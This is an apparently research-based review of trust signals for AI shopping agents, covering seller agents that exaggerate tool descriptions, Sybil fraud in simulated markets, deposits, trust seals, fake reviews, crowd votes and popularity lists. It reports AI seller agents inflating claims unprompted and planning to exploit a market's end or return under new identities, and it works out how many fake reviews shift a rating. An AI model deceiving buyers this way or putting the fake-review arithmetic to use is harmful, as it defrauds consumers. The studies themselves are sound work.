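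The agents could search, exchange messages, make or accept offers and pay, but they could not verify an award because the simulation had no independent rater. A model that ignored the false Michelin listing might have ignored a genuine one too.

Models that resisted false awards still compared offers poorly. They all chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A dishonest business could therefore win customers just by answering quickly, and a rating would help only if the agent checked it before accepting an offer.

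### Seller agents that exaggerate without being told to

In the Magentic experiment, researchers wrote the false claims. Agents that write advertisements may also exaggerate on their own, as Tang, Bai and colleagues found in *Toolflation* (October 2026). They created one market of ten real software tools that fetch data from Amazon and another of ten for Instagram. Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a sample of the tool's output and could rewrite its description. The prompt told the agent only to get its tool chosen more often, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

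Buyer agents read the descriptions and chose a tool to answer a question, such as a product's sales rank. The researchers had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew which tools could answer. Over 19 rounds of rewriting, the descriptions listed more and more kinds of data under all five seller models, including data the tools usually did not return. Under four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers succeeded about as often as before. The longer descriptions sometimes helped them pick out the good tools.

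Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another's claims until their descriptions were nearly alike. The average number of fields that an Amazon tool promised but did not usually deliver rose from 0.4 to 5.6. Although the buyers ran on strong models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, their success rate on the Amazon questions fell from about 89 to 30 percent. Choosing at random would have given 28 percent. The buyers took the first tool on the list in 61 to 79 percent of cases, although the order was random.

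In a shorter test, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when given one extra sentence telling them to claim nothing beyond what their tools returned. But a business that profits from exaggeration has no reason to add that sentence. Buyers may not reward precise claims either. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that agents choosing tools gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise, and that a warning about sales language changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

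Tang and colleagues hid sellers' names and past use from the buyers, so this market had no reputations. They suggest that the platform show, next to each seller's description, its own records of what the tool returns. This would be a kind of performance rating, and it would help only if buyers used it.

### One fraudster behind many sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated used-car market in which twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all AI agents, traded for 50 rounds. Each buyer saw up to five cars at a time, with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, and could buy one or wait. After buying, it learned the car's true quality and could vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive.

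In a Sybil attack, one fraudster controlled three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. These sellers all offered poor cars, worth $5,000 each, and described them as better. A buyer who paid $42,500 for one, believing it was in mint condition, would lose $37,500. When a false seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the fraudster replaced that seller with a new identity whose reputation started at 0.8.

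The fraudster took less than 5 percent of sales revenue with three identities and between 10 and 17 percent with nine, depending on whether the buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Honest sellers' reputations stayed almost perfect, while the false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues concluded that buyers did not use this difference systematically.

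The buyers still avoided most of the fraud, partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round when three sellers were false to six when nine were. If buyers had chosen at random and prices had been similar, nine false sellers out of twelve would have received roughly three quarters of the revenue. The reported results cover only markets in which buyers could see reputations, so they do not show how much the reputations helped.

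Buyers might have used the records better by refusing every seller with a reputation below 0.7. They would have avoided the false sellers whose scores had fallen to 0.5 while still trading with the honest ones. False sellers with new identities would still have passed until buyers voted them down. Raising the limit above 0.8 would exclude these sellers too, but it would also exclude every honest newcomer, a drawback that theory predicts when sellers can easily change names.

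In a gentler approach, the researchers instructed buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and check whether the seller's reputation fitted the description. With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, the instructions reduced the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30 percent without much loss of trade. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

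### Why a badge may work better than a record

The ACES agents gave great weight to a badge that carried no information, while the used-car buyers made limited use of reputations that clearly separated honest sellers from dishonest ones. A badge may be easier to act on because it already gives a judgment, while a reputation score leaves the agent to decide how low is too low and whether a good price makes up for a low score.

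Agents did respond to numbers in ACES, though, where increasing a product's rating by 0.1 raised its chance of a sale from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Those agents compared the ratings of eight similar products, while the used-car buyers also had to weigh each seller's record against a persuasive false description. The experiments also used different models, and neither showed the same agents the same record both as a number and as a badge.

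*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models choosing between Amazon sellers differ widely in how much weight they give to customer feedback, ratings, price and delivery time. Instructions could change these weights. When told to value fast delivery, one model chose the faster seller 69.3 percent of the time, up from 53.9 percent. A developer who wants an agent to act on a reputation score therefore has good reason to specify how, and a fixed cut-off in the software would be more predictable than the model's judgement.

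Turning records into badges would make them easier to use, but it would also give the rater more power. If a badge affects agents as strongly as it did in ACES, a small change in the rater's cut-off could move a large share of sales from one shop to another.

### Deposits that back a claim

A market can also make lying expensive, so buyers depend less on reputations. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants, which are deposits that sellers lose if a buyer proves a claim false. Sellers chose whether to offer a high- or low-quality product, how to advertise it and whether to attach a warrant. GPT-4o controlled both buyers and sellers.

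A seller earned $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality product and $6 from selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one. The deceived buyer lost $4. With a warrant, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and, if the challenge succeeded, collect the seller's $8 deposit. The dishonest seller then lost $2 overall, and the buyer gained $3.

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller can expect to earn 6 − 8p dollars from it. When p is above 0.25, this is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale, so warrants can deter fraud even if most victims never complain.

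| Average over five runs | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of falsely advertised products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Falsely advertised products fell from about 13 to 3 percent of sales. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted, every seller in the market with reputations alone planned to exploit the market's approaching end, when a bad reputation would no longer matter. About 63 percent also showed an intention to leave and return under a new identity. A deposit removes much of the benefit of both plans, because the seller loses money on the sale itself.

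The results depended heavily on the set-up. In another test, sellers could communicate and received messages about financial pressure. False sales averaged only 7 to 10 with reputations alone, a larger drop than warrants had produced in the main test. Warrants brought false sales close to zero when the messages were about platform fees or debt, but barely reduced them when the messages were about a price war. Profits and buyers' gains were still higher with warrants in all three cases.

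Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea earlier with 250 human participants. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, they studied deception by AI agents over about 5,000 rounds of product sales and found that staked claims, on which a seller risks money, limited the deception. According to Lei and colleagues, the AI agents were the sellers and the humans were the buyers, so the effect does not seem to require AI on both sides.

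A deposit large enough to deter a fake web shop could burden honest ones. Suppose a shop charges $500 for a television and makes $50 on an honest sale, but would keep the full $500 if it sent nothing. If a quarter of victims claimed the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $1,800 per sale to make fraud less profitable than honest trade. If 90 percent claimed it, just over $500 would be enough. Somebody must also hold the money and settle disputes. In the simulation, every challenge revealed the product's true quality, but on the web a shop and its customer may disagree about whether a parcel arrived. Whoever settles the dispute would face the same temptations as any other certifier.

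### From a simulated market to the open web

All of these markets have an operator that knows every seller and controls what buyers see. In ACES, only the shop could award the Overall Pick badge, so a seller could not forge it. On an unfamiliar website, the owner is both the seller and the shop, and can give every product such a badge. In *ScamWorld*, removing fake trust signals did not make scams less successful, which is a reason not to assume that agents would trust a stranger's badge as much as the one in ACES.

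The shopping was also simpler than usual, because the ACES agents chose from a single page and did not read reviews or go back and forth between products. Visiting several shops gives an agent more chances to notice a problem but also to land on a fake site.

The reputations in the used-car market were more reliable than most ratings on the web. The fraudster controlled sellers but no buyers, so he could not vote for his own cars or against his rivals'. Every voter had bought a car from the seller and learned its true quality at once. A customer of a fake web shop, by contrast, may wait weeks before realising that nothing will arrive, and by then the shop may have moved to another domain.

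The researchers also set how common fraud was, for instance by giving the fraudster three, six or nine of the twelve sellers. An agent that sees a seal on a real website needs to know how often sites with that seal are dishonest compared with sites that have no seal, and researchers can find this out only by counting real websites.

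## Measurements of websites that carry trust seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites certified by TRUSTe with other popular websites. TRUSTe was then the best-known website certifier, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. By Edelman's measure, 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. A draft appeared in 2006 and a journal version in 2011.

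Edelman began with about half a million of the web's most visited sites, according to a large American internet provider. He marked those on TRUSTe's member list and looked up each site's record at SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software typed a different email address into every form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Other checks covered excessive pop-ups, scams, attacks on visitors' computers and links to other bad sites.

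| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Copied seals cannot explain the result, because Edelman took the members from TRUSTe's list rather than searching web pages for the seal. An agent that checked with TRUSTe directly would have received the same list.

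Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the sites that seek a certificate are less trustworthy than those that do not. A dubious site gains more from looking respectable than a famous one does, and a certifier that checks lightly will approve it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. It charged up to $7,999 a year and, according to a fact sheet Edelman cites, had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

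### Controls and the change over time

Certified sites still did worse on the tests after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also repeated the comparison using only complex sites, meaning those with sign-up forms or downloads, because simple sites have fewer ways to fail. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. His estimates imply that complex sites with the seal were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as complex sites without it.

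Old copies of TRUSTe's member list show when the dubious sites joined. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4 percent apparently because it covers all members, including less popular sites. Edelman could not observe sites' past behavior, so he applied SiteAdvisor's verdicts from the time of his study to every year. The trend therefore reflects which sites joined and left, and cannot show whether individual members became worse.

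A seal that doesn't indicate a trustworthy site should lose its value once buyers notice. Edelman suggests that it can survive if some buyers learn slowly, because respectable founding members give it a good reputation that later members benefit from. A language model's information could also be out of date if it learned the seal's reputation from old web pages.

### BBBOnline's stricter seal

BBBOnline, a competing certifier run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. An applicant for its privacy seal had to belong to a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. Edelman reports that people in the industry credited the better result to this detailed evaluation.

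The BBBOnline result rests on only three untrustworthy sites among 287 members. At the general rate of 2.5 percent, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7 percent of the time. The evidence that sites with the seal were more trustworthy than average is therefore weak. The evidence that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's problem is stronger, because about 16 of its members would have been untrustworthy at TRUSTe's rate.

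The strict checks were slow, and applicants faced a backlog. BBBOnline reported issuing only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. The bureau checked the roughly 50,000 members of its separate reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal. An agent would therefore seldom have encountered the more trustworthy privacy seal.

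A similar pattern appears in product certificates. *sec-certs* (2023) examined Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of hardware and software. For most types of requirement, products certified to stricter standards had fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities. This is a correlation, and makers who expect to pass a strict evaluation may already build safer products. The certificate would help buyers choose safer products even if the evaluation itself did not improve them.

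### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the commercial firm whose data he used, and disclosed this both in the paper and in a blog post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. Treating SiteAdvisor's verdicts as the truth about another rater's members also makes SiteAdvisor look good. Edelman answered that its method "speaks for itself".

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion in a reply to the draft. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change something before they passed. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe, as an accreditation programme, would err towards calling them trustworthy.

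TRUSTe's rejection rate is compatible with adverse selection. Out of 1,000 applicants, TRUSTe would reject 120 and certify 880, and at Edelman's rate about 48 of the certified sites would be untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share of all applicants would then be between 4.8 percent, if all the rejected applicants were honest, and about 17 percent, if none were. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the rate among other popular sites. If SiteAdvisor's verdicts were sound, untrustworthy sites must have applied more often than others, and TRUSTe's screening removed too few of them.

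The objection about privacy is harder to dismiss. TRUSTe's privacy seal set no limits on the software a site distributed or the number of emails it sent. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week from many senders. Its privacy policy allowed sharing, so it could give visitors' addresses to marketers without breaking its promises. Edelman answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is a fair point about people, but an agent's developer could find out what a seal covers and use it only for that. Even then, the agent would need information about how much email could result before entering a user's address in a form.

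TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. It said that two, including Maxmoolah, had left the programme. A third, Webhancer, made tracking software that Edelman had often seen installed without users' consent, and TRUSTe said Webhancer would have to submit the software to a new certification programme. According to TRUSTe, the fourth, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was on the member list because of a database error. Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for more than 13 months and that TRUSTe should not have issued it. He added that six near-identical sites from the company behind FunWebProducts were on the list, and that at least some of these mistaken entries had been there for 17 months or longer.

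An independent lookup can thus return a wrong answer even when nobody has attacked the rater. But the error does not overturn Edelman's result. Even if all seven sites were among his 50 untrustworthy ones, removing them would leave 43 out of 917, or 4.7 percent, still well above 2.5 percent. The US Federal Trade Commission later brought its own case against TRUSTe.

### What the seal should have told an agent

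Converting Edelman's counts to odds makes it easy to combine a seal with other evidence. Among certified sites, 50 were untrustworthy and 874 were trustworthy, so the odds of a site being untrustworthy were about 1 to 17.5. Among uncertified sites, the odds were 13,148 to 515,309, or about 1 to 39. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 2.2, so a seal should have led an agent to raise its odds that a site was untrustworthy 2.2-fold.

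Comparing certification rates gives the same ratio of 2.2. TRUSTe had certified 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17 percent of the trustworthy ones. Edelman shows that a seal is reassuring only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

An agent might judge from other evidence that an unfamiliar site has a 20 percent chance of being untrustworthy, or odds of 1 to 4. If the same ratio of 2.2 applied to such sites, the seal would change the odds to 2.2 to 4, or a 36 percent chance. With the smaller ratio of about 1.5 for complex sites, the chance would rise to 27 percent. The 2.2 ratio is somewhat uncertain because the sample included only 50 untrustworthy members, which is compatible with a ratio between about 1.7 and 3.0.

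Even so, about 95 percent of the certified sites passed. An agent that refused every site with the seal would have wrongly blocked 874 sites to avoid 50 bad ones. It would have done better to ignore the seal and check each site in some other way.

### What a good seal would require

A seal is good evidence only if its certifier rejects dishonest shops much more reliably than TRUSTe did. The table uses an invented base rate of one dishonest shop in ten, because the true rate depends on where an agent finds its shops.

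| Honest shops with the seal | Dishonest shops with the seal | Chance that a shop with the seal is dishonest | Chance that a shop without it is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% (TRUSTe's ratio) | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 50% |

A seal cuts the risk from 10 percent to about 1 percent only if it is ten times as common among honest shops as among dishonest ones. The last two rows both meet this condition, so the seal is equally reassuring in each, but a missing seal means different things. If only a fifth of honest shops have the seal, an agent learns almost nothing from its absence. If nine in ten have it, a shop without it is as likely to be dishonest as honest, though an agent that avoided all such shops would still reject a tenth of the honest ones.

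These percentages are of all shops, but a certifier sees only those that apply. Suppose 10 percent of honest shops apply and the certifier passes 95 percent of them. If 30 percent of dishonest shops apply, the certifier can pass only about 3 percent of those and still meet the ten-to-one condition. A certifier has to be stricter when its seal is more attractive to fraudsters. If agents began to favour shops with a particular seal, its certifier would have to tighten its checks to keep the seal equally informative.

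An agent that reads the seal from the page must also allow for copied seals. In the fourth row, if another 10 percent of dishonest shops displayed a copied seal, the chance that a shop with the seal was dishonest would rise from 1 to 6 percent. An agent would avoid this increase by checking the certifier's list.

### Security seals and what the scans missed

Some seals certify that a website is secure against attack. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten providers of such seals, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. A provider typically scans a client's site every day or week for vulnerabilities, and sometimes for malware. Passing the scan does not show that the owner is honest, since a fraudster can run a secure shop. Security still matters to shoppers, because a thief can steal their card details from an honest shop that is poorly protected.

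The researchers found 8,302 websites with these seals, more than a third of which were shops. They matched 2,238 of them with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, and checked both groups for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three signs differed significantly between the groups, and two of those favoured the sites without seals, so by this measure a visitor could learn almost nothing about a site's security from its seal.

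To find out why, Van Goethem and colleagues built a web shop with known flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the providers. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws that its scan could have covered, and two providers found none. Half of the providers missed a textbook case of a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the shop's database. The researchers could not test the other two providers because those checked that a real business existed. This check may also deter some fraudsters.

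The researchers suggest a commercial reason for the weak scans. A security tester can tolerate false alarms, but a paying customer will object to losing a seal because of one, so a provider may prefer a scanner that misses real problems. A dishonest owner can also evade the scan by cloaking, which means showing the scanner a harmless page in place of the real site. When the researchers did this with the flawed shop, none of the providers' scans detected the flaws.

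The researchers also asked 1,000 websites with seals for permission to look for weaknesses by hand, and nine agreed. They spent no more than eight hours on each site and found severe vulnerabilities in seven. In three of the four shops among them, the researchers could order goods or services at prices they chose. Nine volunteer sites are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but all nine had passed their seal providers' scans.

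Removing a seal can also alert attackers. Most of the providers hide the seal when a customer fails to fix a vulnerability in time, and they never display a negative one. An ordinary visitor then sees a page with no seal, but an attacker who monitors many sites can notice the change and infer that the site probably has an unrepaired flaw. During two months of daily visits, 333 sites had an invisible seal for at least one day. Providers can avoid this by leaving the seal in place, as the provider of the most common seal in the sample did, but then visitors can't tell from the seal whether the site passed. Van Goethem and colleagues saw no technical solution and concluded that owners have to fix problems before the deadline. Any public rating that changes quickly in response to security flaws would create the same conflict between informing visitors and alerting attackers.

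Seals can mislead even when they link to the provider's real website. The researchers found that a phishing page could display a working seal from any of the ten providers. A visitor who clicked the seal would reach a genuine confirmation page naming the site that had earned it. A person might overlook the different name, but software can easily compare it with the address of the page the agent is visiting.

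Both of these measurements are old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the seals in use today. In a more limited check, reported by the trade publication Computable, KPN Security examined about 1,000 Dutch web shops and found suspicious features in 46, such as invalid seal logos, false company registration numbers and missing encryption. It also found seals that did not exist. The check shows that false seals occur, but it did not measure how often shops with genuine seals cheat, so an agent's developer cannot calculate odds from it as they can from Edelman's figures for TRUSTe.

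### How people respond to seals

Shops have a reason to buy seals even if the seals are poor evidence. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (Özpolat et al., 2013) analysed 9,098 visits to an online shop that randomly showed visitors either a seal or no seal. Visitors who saw the seal were more likely to buy. A large seal provider ran the experiment and had an interest in this result, but random assignment makes the experiment better evidence than the customer testimonials that providers usually rely on.

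Özpolat and Jank, in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that seals helped small shops and first-time shoppers most, and that displaying more than two could make a purchase less likely. A fraudster who imitates a small shop and sells mainly to first-time shoppers is therefore well placed to profit from a seal, though displaying several may not help.

People seldom know what the seals mean. In *Security Education against Phishing*, Kirlappos and Sasse (2012) asked 36 people to choose one of six websites from which to buy a festival ticket. Logos influenced 13 of them, but none could explain why a logo made a site trustworthy. Six trusted the seal of VeriSign, a security company, because they had seen it on other sites they trusted. Ecommerce News' *Online shoppers also trust fake trustmarks* describes a German survey in which more people said they knew a seal invented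 for the study than said they knew some real ones.

*Safe or Scam?* (Schrittwieser, Ekelhart and colleagues, 2024) reports a mock shopping experiment in which 646 people bought a backpack from one of three shops. An honest shop had a real seal, a disguised scam shop had only a seal's logo, and an obvious scam shop had spelling mistakes, lower prices and no seal. Nearly half of the participants, 318, bought from the obvious scam, while 178 bought from the honest shop and 149 from the disguised scam. Only 118 people paid any attention to the seals and 36 clicked on one, but those who did bought most often from the honest shop. They may have been more careful shoppers in general. Participants also did not spend their own money. An agent can follow a seal's link with much less effort than a person can, although the agents in the *ScamWorld* experiment also seldom investigated.

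Kirlappos and Sasse also tested something closer to an independent rating, a tool that showed half of their participants a coloured light outside the web page: green for a genuine site, yellow or grey for an uncertain one and red for a dangerous one. The researchers chose the colours for the experiment. Ten of the 18 people with the tool bought from a green site, compared with five of the 18 without it, but these groups are too small to measure the effect precisely. Nobody with the tool chose the red site. The other eight bought from yellow or grey sites, and all eight said that the possible savings were a reason to ignore the green ones.

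## Measurements of reviews, crowd votes, popularity lists and blocklists

Most websites carry no seal, so an agent will more often find other ratings, such as customer reviews, votes on whether a site is dangerous, lists of popular domains, and blocklists. Researchers have measured how people manipulate reviews and popularity lists, how well crowds judge websites, and how many dangerous sites blocklists miss.

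### Who buys fake reviews

A skilled fake review reads like a real one, so researchers have often relied on indirect evidence. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night there in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore required paying for a room and left a credit card record. If one kind of hotel has unusually many five-star reviews on TripAdvisor but not on Expedia, fakes are a likely explanation.

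The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, 37 of them with five stars. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews there than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These estimates assume that users of the two sites compared in the study feel the same way about chains and independents.

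Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurants on the review site Yelp and used the reviews caught by Yelp's filter as a proxy for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had many close competitors. Many small web shops are also independent and face a lot of competition, so their owners have strong reasons to fake reviews. An agent depends most on reviews when judging these shops because it knows least about them.

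*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 products over nine months, using research assistants who joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. In 2020 it found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with roughly 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. The reviewer bought the product on Amazon and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, $6.24 on average. Amazon labelled these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewers had bought the products.

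The products already averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers looking for paid reviews, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Only 14 percent had fewer than four stars, compared with 19.5 percent of competitors. An agent that rejected everything below four stars would therefore have kept a larger share of the products with paid reviews than of their competitors. Earlier fake reviews may have contributed to those ratings.

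After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, the weekly average of new ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time, so He and colleagues isolated the effect of the reviews by using a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions did not get the usual boost, so their products served as a comparison group. The researchers concluded that the fake reviews themselves caused a significant increase in sales.

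The increase in ratings faded within two to four weeks. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews was 70 percent higher than before, which suggests that many customers felt misled. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, after an average of more than 100 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so an agent that read the rating during or soon after a campaign would usually have seen a score that included the fake reviews.

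### What a higher rating costs

*Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the Amazon study, calculates how many extra sales a fake review must bring in to cover its cost. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, each fake review costs the seller about $19.40, which covers the free product, Amazon's 8 percent commission, about 6.6 percent in sales tax and a 2.9 percent PayPal fee. A genuine sale earns $8 after production costs and the commission, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to break even. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1. At the same price, fake reviews are therefore more profitable for goods that cost less to make.

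Most of that $19.40 is the cost of the product. A fraudulent shop with its own website can take an order from a paid reviewer, refund it and send nothing. If a review platform accepts the shop's order number as proof of purchase, a "verified" review costs the shop little more than the payment fee and the reviewer's reward.

The number of fake votes a seller needs depends on how many genuine votes there are. Suppose n genuine votes have an average of m, and the seller wants to raise the average to t by adding k five-star votes. The new average is (nm + 5k)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

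k = n(t − m)/(5 − t)

Raising the average of 200 genuine votes from 4.2 to 4.3 takes 29 bought five-star votes (200 × 0.1/0.7, rounded up). At $19.40 each, they would cost about $560. In the ACES mock shop, a 0.1-point rise in a product's rating made agents clearly more likely to choose it.

| Genuine votes, averaging 4.2 | Five-star votes to reach 4.3 | Five-star votes to reach 4.5 | Five-star votes to reach 4.8 | One-star votes to fall to 4.1 |
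|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 12 | 60 | 1 |
| 200 | 29 | 120 | 600 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 286 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 65 |

Faking a high average across thousands of votes is expensive, but a new shop with 20 reviews can move its average by buying three fake ones. The formula assumes a plain average. If the platform gives recent votes more weight, fakes have a larger effect because they are recent. Rounding can also help the seller. If a platform displays 4.25 as 4.3, the seller with 200 genuine votes needs only 14 fakes.

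Lowering a competitor's average takes far fewer votes than raising one's own, because a one-star vote is much further from 4.2 than a five-star vote is. Lowering the average of n votes from m to t takes k = n(m − t)/(t − 1) one-star votes, so a drop of 0.1 takes 7 votes, compared with 29 for a rise of 0.1. On Amazon, He and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because the attacker would have to pay the full price of the competitor's product for each vote. Where anyone can post, as on TripAdvisor at the time of the hotel study, the attacker avoids this cost.

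### Crowds that vote on websites

Some services ask volunteers to judge websites. On PhishTank, anyone can submit a suspected phishing address, and registered users vote on whether it is phishing. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined 200,908 addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007. Although 3,798 people took part, 25 moderators cast 74 percent of the votes.

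Participation in PhishTank followed a power law, in which a few people do many times more than the rest. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share who cast more than x votes was about (x/30)^−0.646. By this formula, 23 percent of them cast more than 300 votes and 5 percent cast more than 3,000. An attacker who won over one very active voter could therefore influence many verdicts. PhishTank could not solve this by capping the number of votes per person, because the cap would exclude the people who contribute the most.

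The verdicts were mostly right. Voters rejected only 3 percent of submissions, and many of those were honest mistakes. The rejection rate fell with experience, from 44 percent for people who submitted only one address to 1.2 percent for the most active submitters.

PhishTank kept no public record of reversed verdicts, so Moore and Clayton rechecked the database regularly and found 42 reversals. Voters had cleared a real phishing site in three cases and wrongly labeled a site as phishing in the other 39. Nine of those 39 sites were other kinds of scam, but 30 were legitimate, most of them banks, and one of the addresses was eBay's main domain. The voters had been unanimous in 12 of the 42 cases, so an agent could not have relied on unanimity as a sign of accuracy.

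Voters also tended to make the same mistakes. Moore and Clayton found 161 people who voted mostly on disputed addresses. These people voted on the same addresses nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. They could have been coordinating, but Moore and Clayton thought it more likely that well-meaning people had found the same sites confusing. Either way, ten such votes are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

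PhishTank gave more weight to voters with a good record, but such a record was easy to get. Because 97 percent of submissions were phishing, somebody who voted "phishing" every time would be right 97 percent of the time. One criminal group was also behind 60 percent of the submissions, and its addresses followed a recognisable pattern, so an attacker could have written a program to vote on them correctly. The attacker could then have used the extra weight to help pass a phishing site as legitimate or get a bank's site labelled as phishing. Moore and Clayton described this attack as a possibility and had not seen it happen. They suggested that PhishTank rely only on its moderators if it suspected such an attack, which would return the decisions to a central authority.

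Voting was also slow. PhishTank took an average of 46 hours to reach a verdict (median 15 hours), while a security company whose own employees checked addresses took an average of 8 seconds to confirm them. Over a four-week comparison, PhishTank missed 35 percent of the ordinary phishing addresses on the company's list, and the company missed 31 percent of those on PhishTank's.

Web of Trust asked its users for a broader judgement of whether a website was safe. *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* (Chia and Knapskog, 2012) found that Web of Trust identified more bad domains than three automated services did. A few users again made most of the contributions. People can report harm that a scanner cannot observe, such as a parcel that never arrived, so crowds may be more useful against dishonest shops than against phishing. However, somebody has to be harmed first,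 and people need time to notice the harm before they can report it.

### Popular domains and old domains

Software can trust popular domains instead of judging each site directly. In *Tranco*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2019) showed that anyone could alter the rankings on the four main popularity lists of the time. A single web request could be enough to change a domain's rank on Alexa, the best known of the four. They pointed out that attackers could manipulate rankings to get malicious domains onto lists of approved sites.

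The paper's own list, also called Tranco, makes manipulation harder by combining the four lists over 30 days. A domain gets 1/r points for each day it holds rank r on a list. If a fraudster gets a shop to rank 10,000 on one list for one day, the shop earns 1/10,000 of a point. A domain that held rank R on all four lists for 30 days would earn 120/R, which equals the shop's score when R is 1.2 million, so the shop would probably not make the top million. If the fraudster kept the shop at rank 10,000 on one list for all 30 days, it would end up near rank 40,000. The method therefore makes brief manipulation nearly useless, but sustained manipulation can still work with more effort.

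A genuinely popular domain can also host fraudulent pages. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, recorded how 90,356 phishing domains went offline. Their counts imply that about 45 percent of these domains were on web-hosting services such as Wix rather than on the attackers' own servers. If a popularity list ranks only the hosting company's main domain, software that relies on the list will treat a phishing page there as part of a well-known site.

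A fraudster can also acquire a good record by registering a domain that its previous owner has let expire. In *Domain-Z*, Lever, Walls and colleagues (2016) measured this over six years. Among expired domains that attackers had re-registered, they found 27,758 on public blocklists and 238,279 that malware had contacted. They also developed a way to detect probable changes of owner from the internet's address records. A rater could use such a method to reset a domain's score when the owner changes, but an honest buyer of an established shop would then lose the shop's good record too.

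Domain age has a similar weakness. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that blocklists took a median of 16.3 days after registration to detect domains that attackers had registered, though some of these domains may have sat unused for part of that time. For legitimate domains that attackers had broken into, the median was 86 days, but this includes the time before the break-in, so the phishing itself may have gone unnoticed for less time. An agent that distrusted new domains would be suspicious of many of the domains attackers had registered but few of those they had broken into.

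### How much Safe Browsing covers

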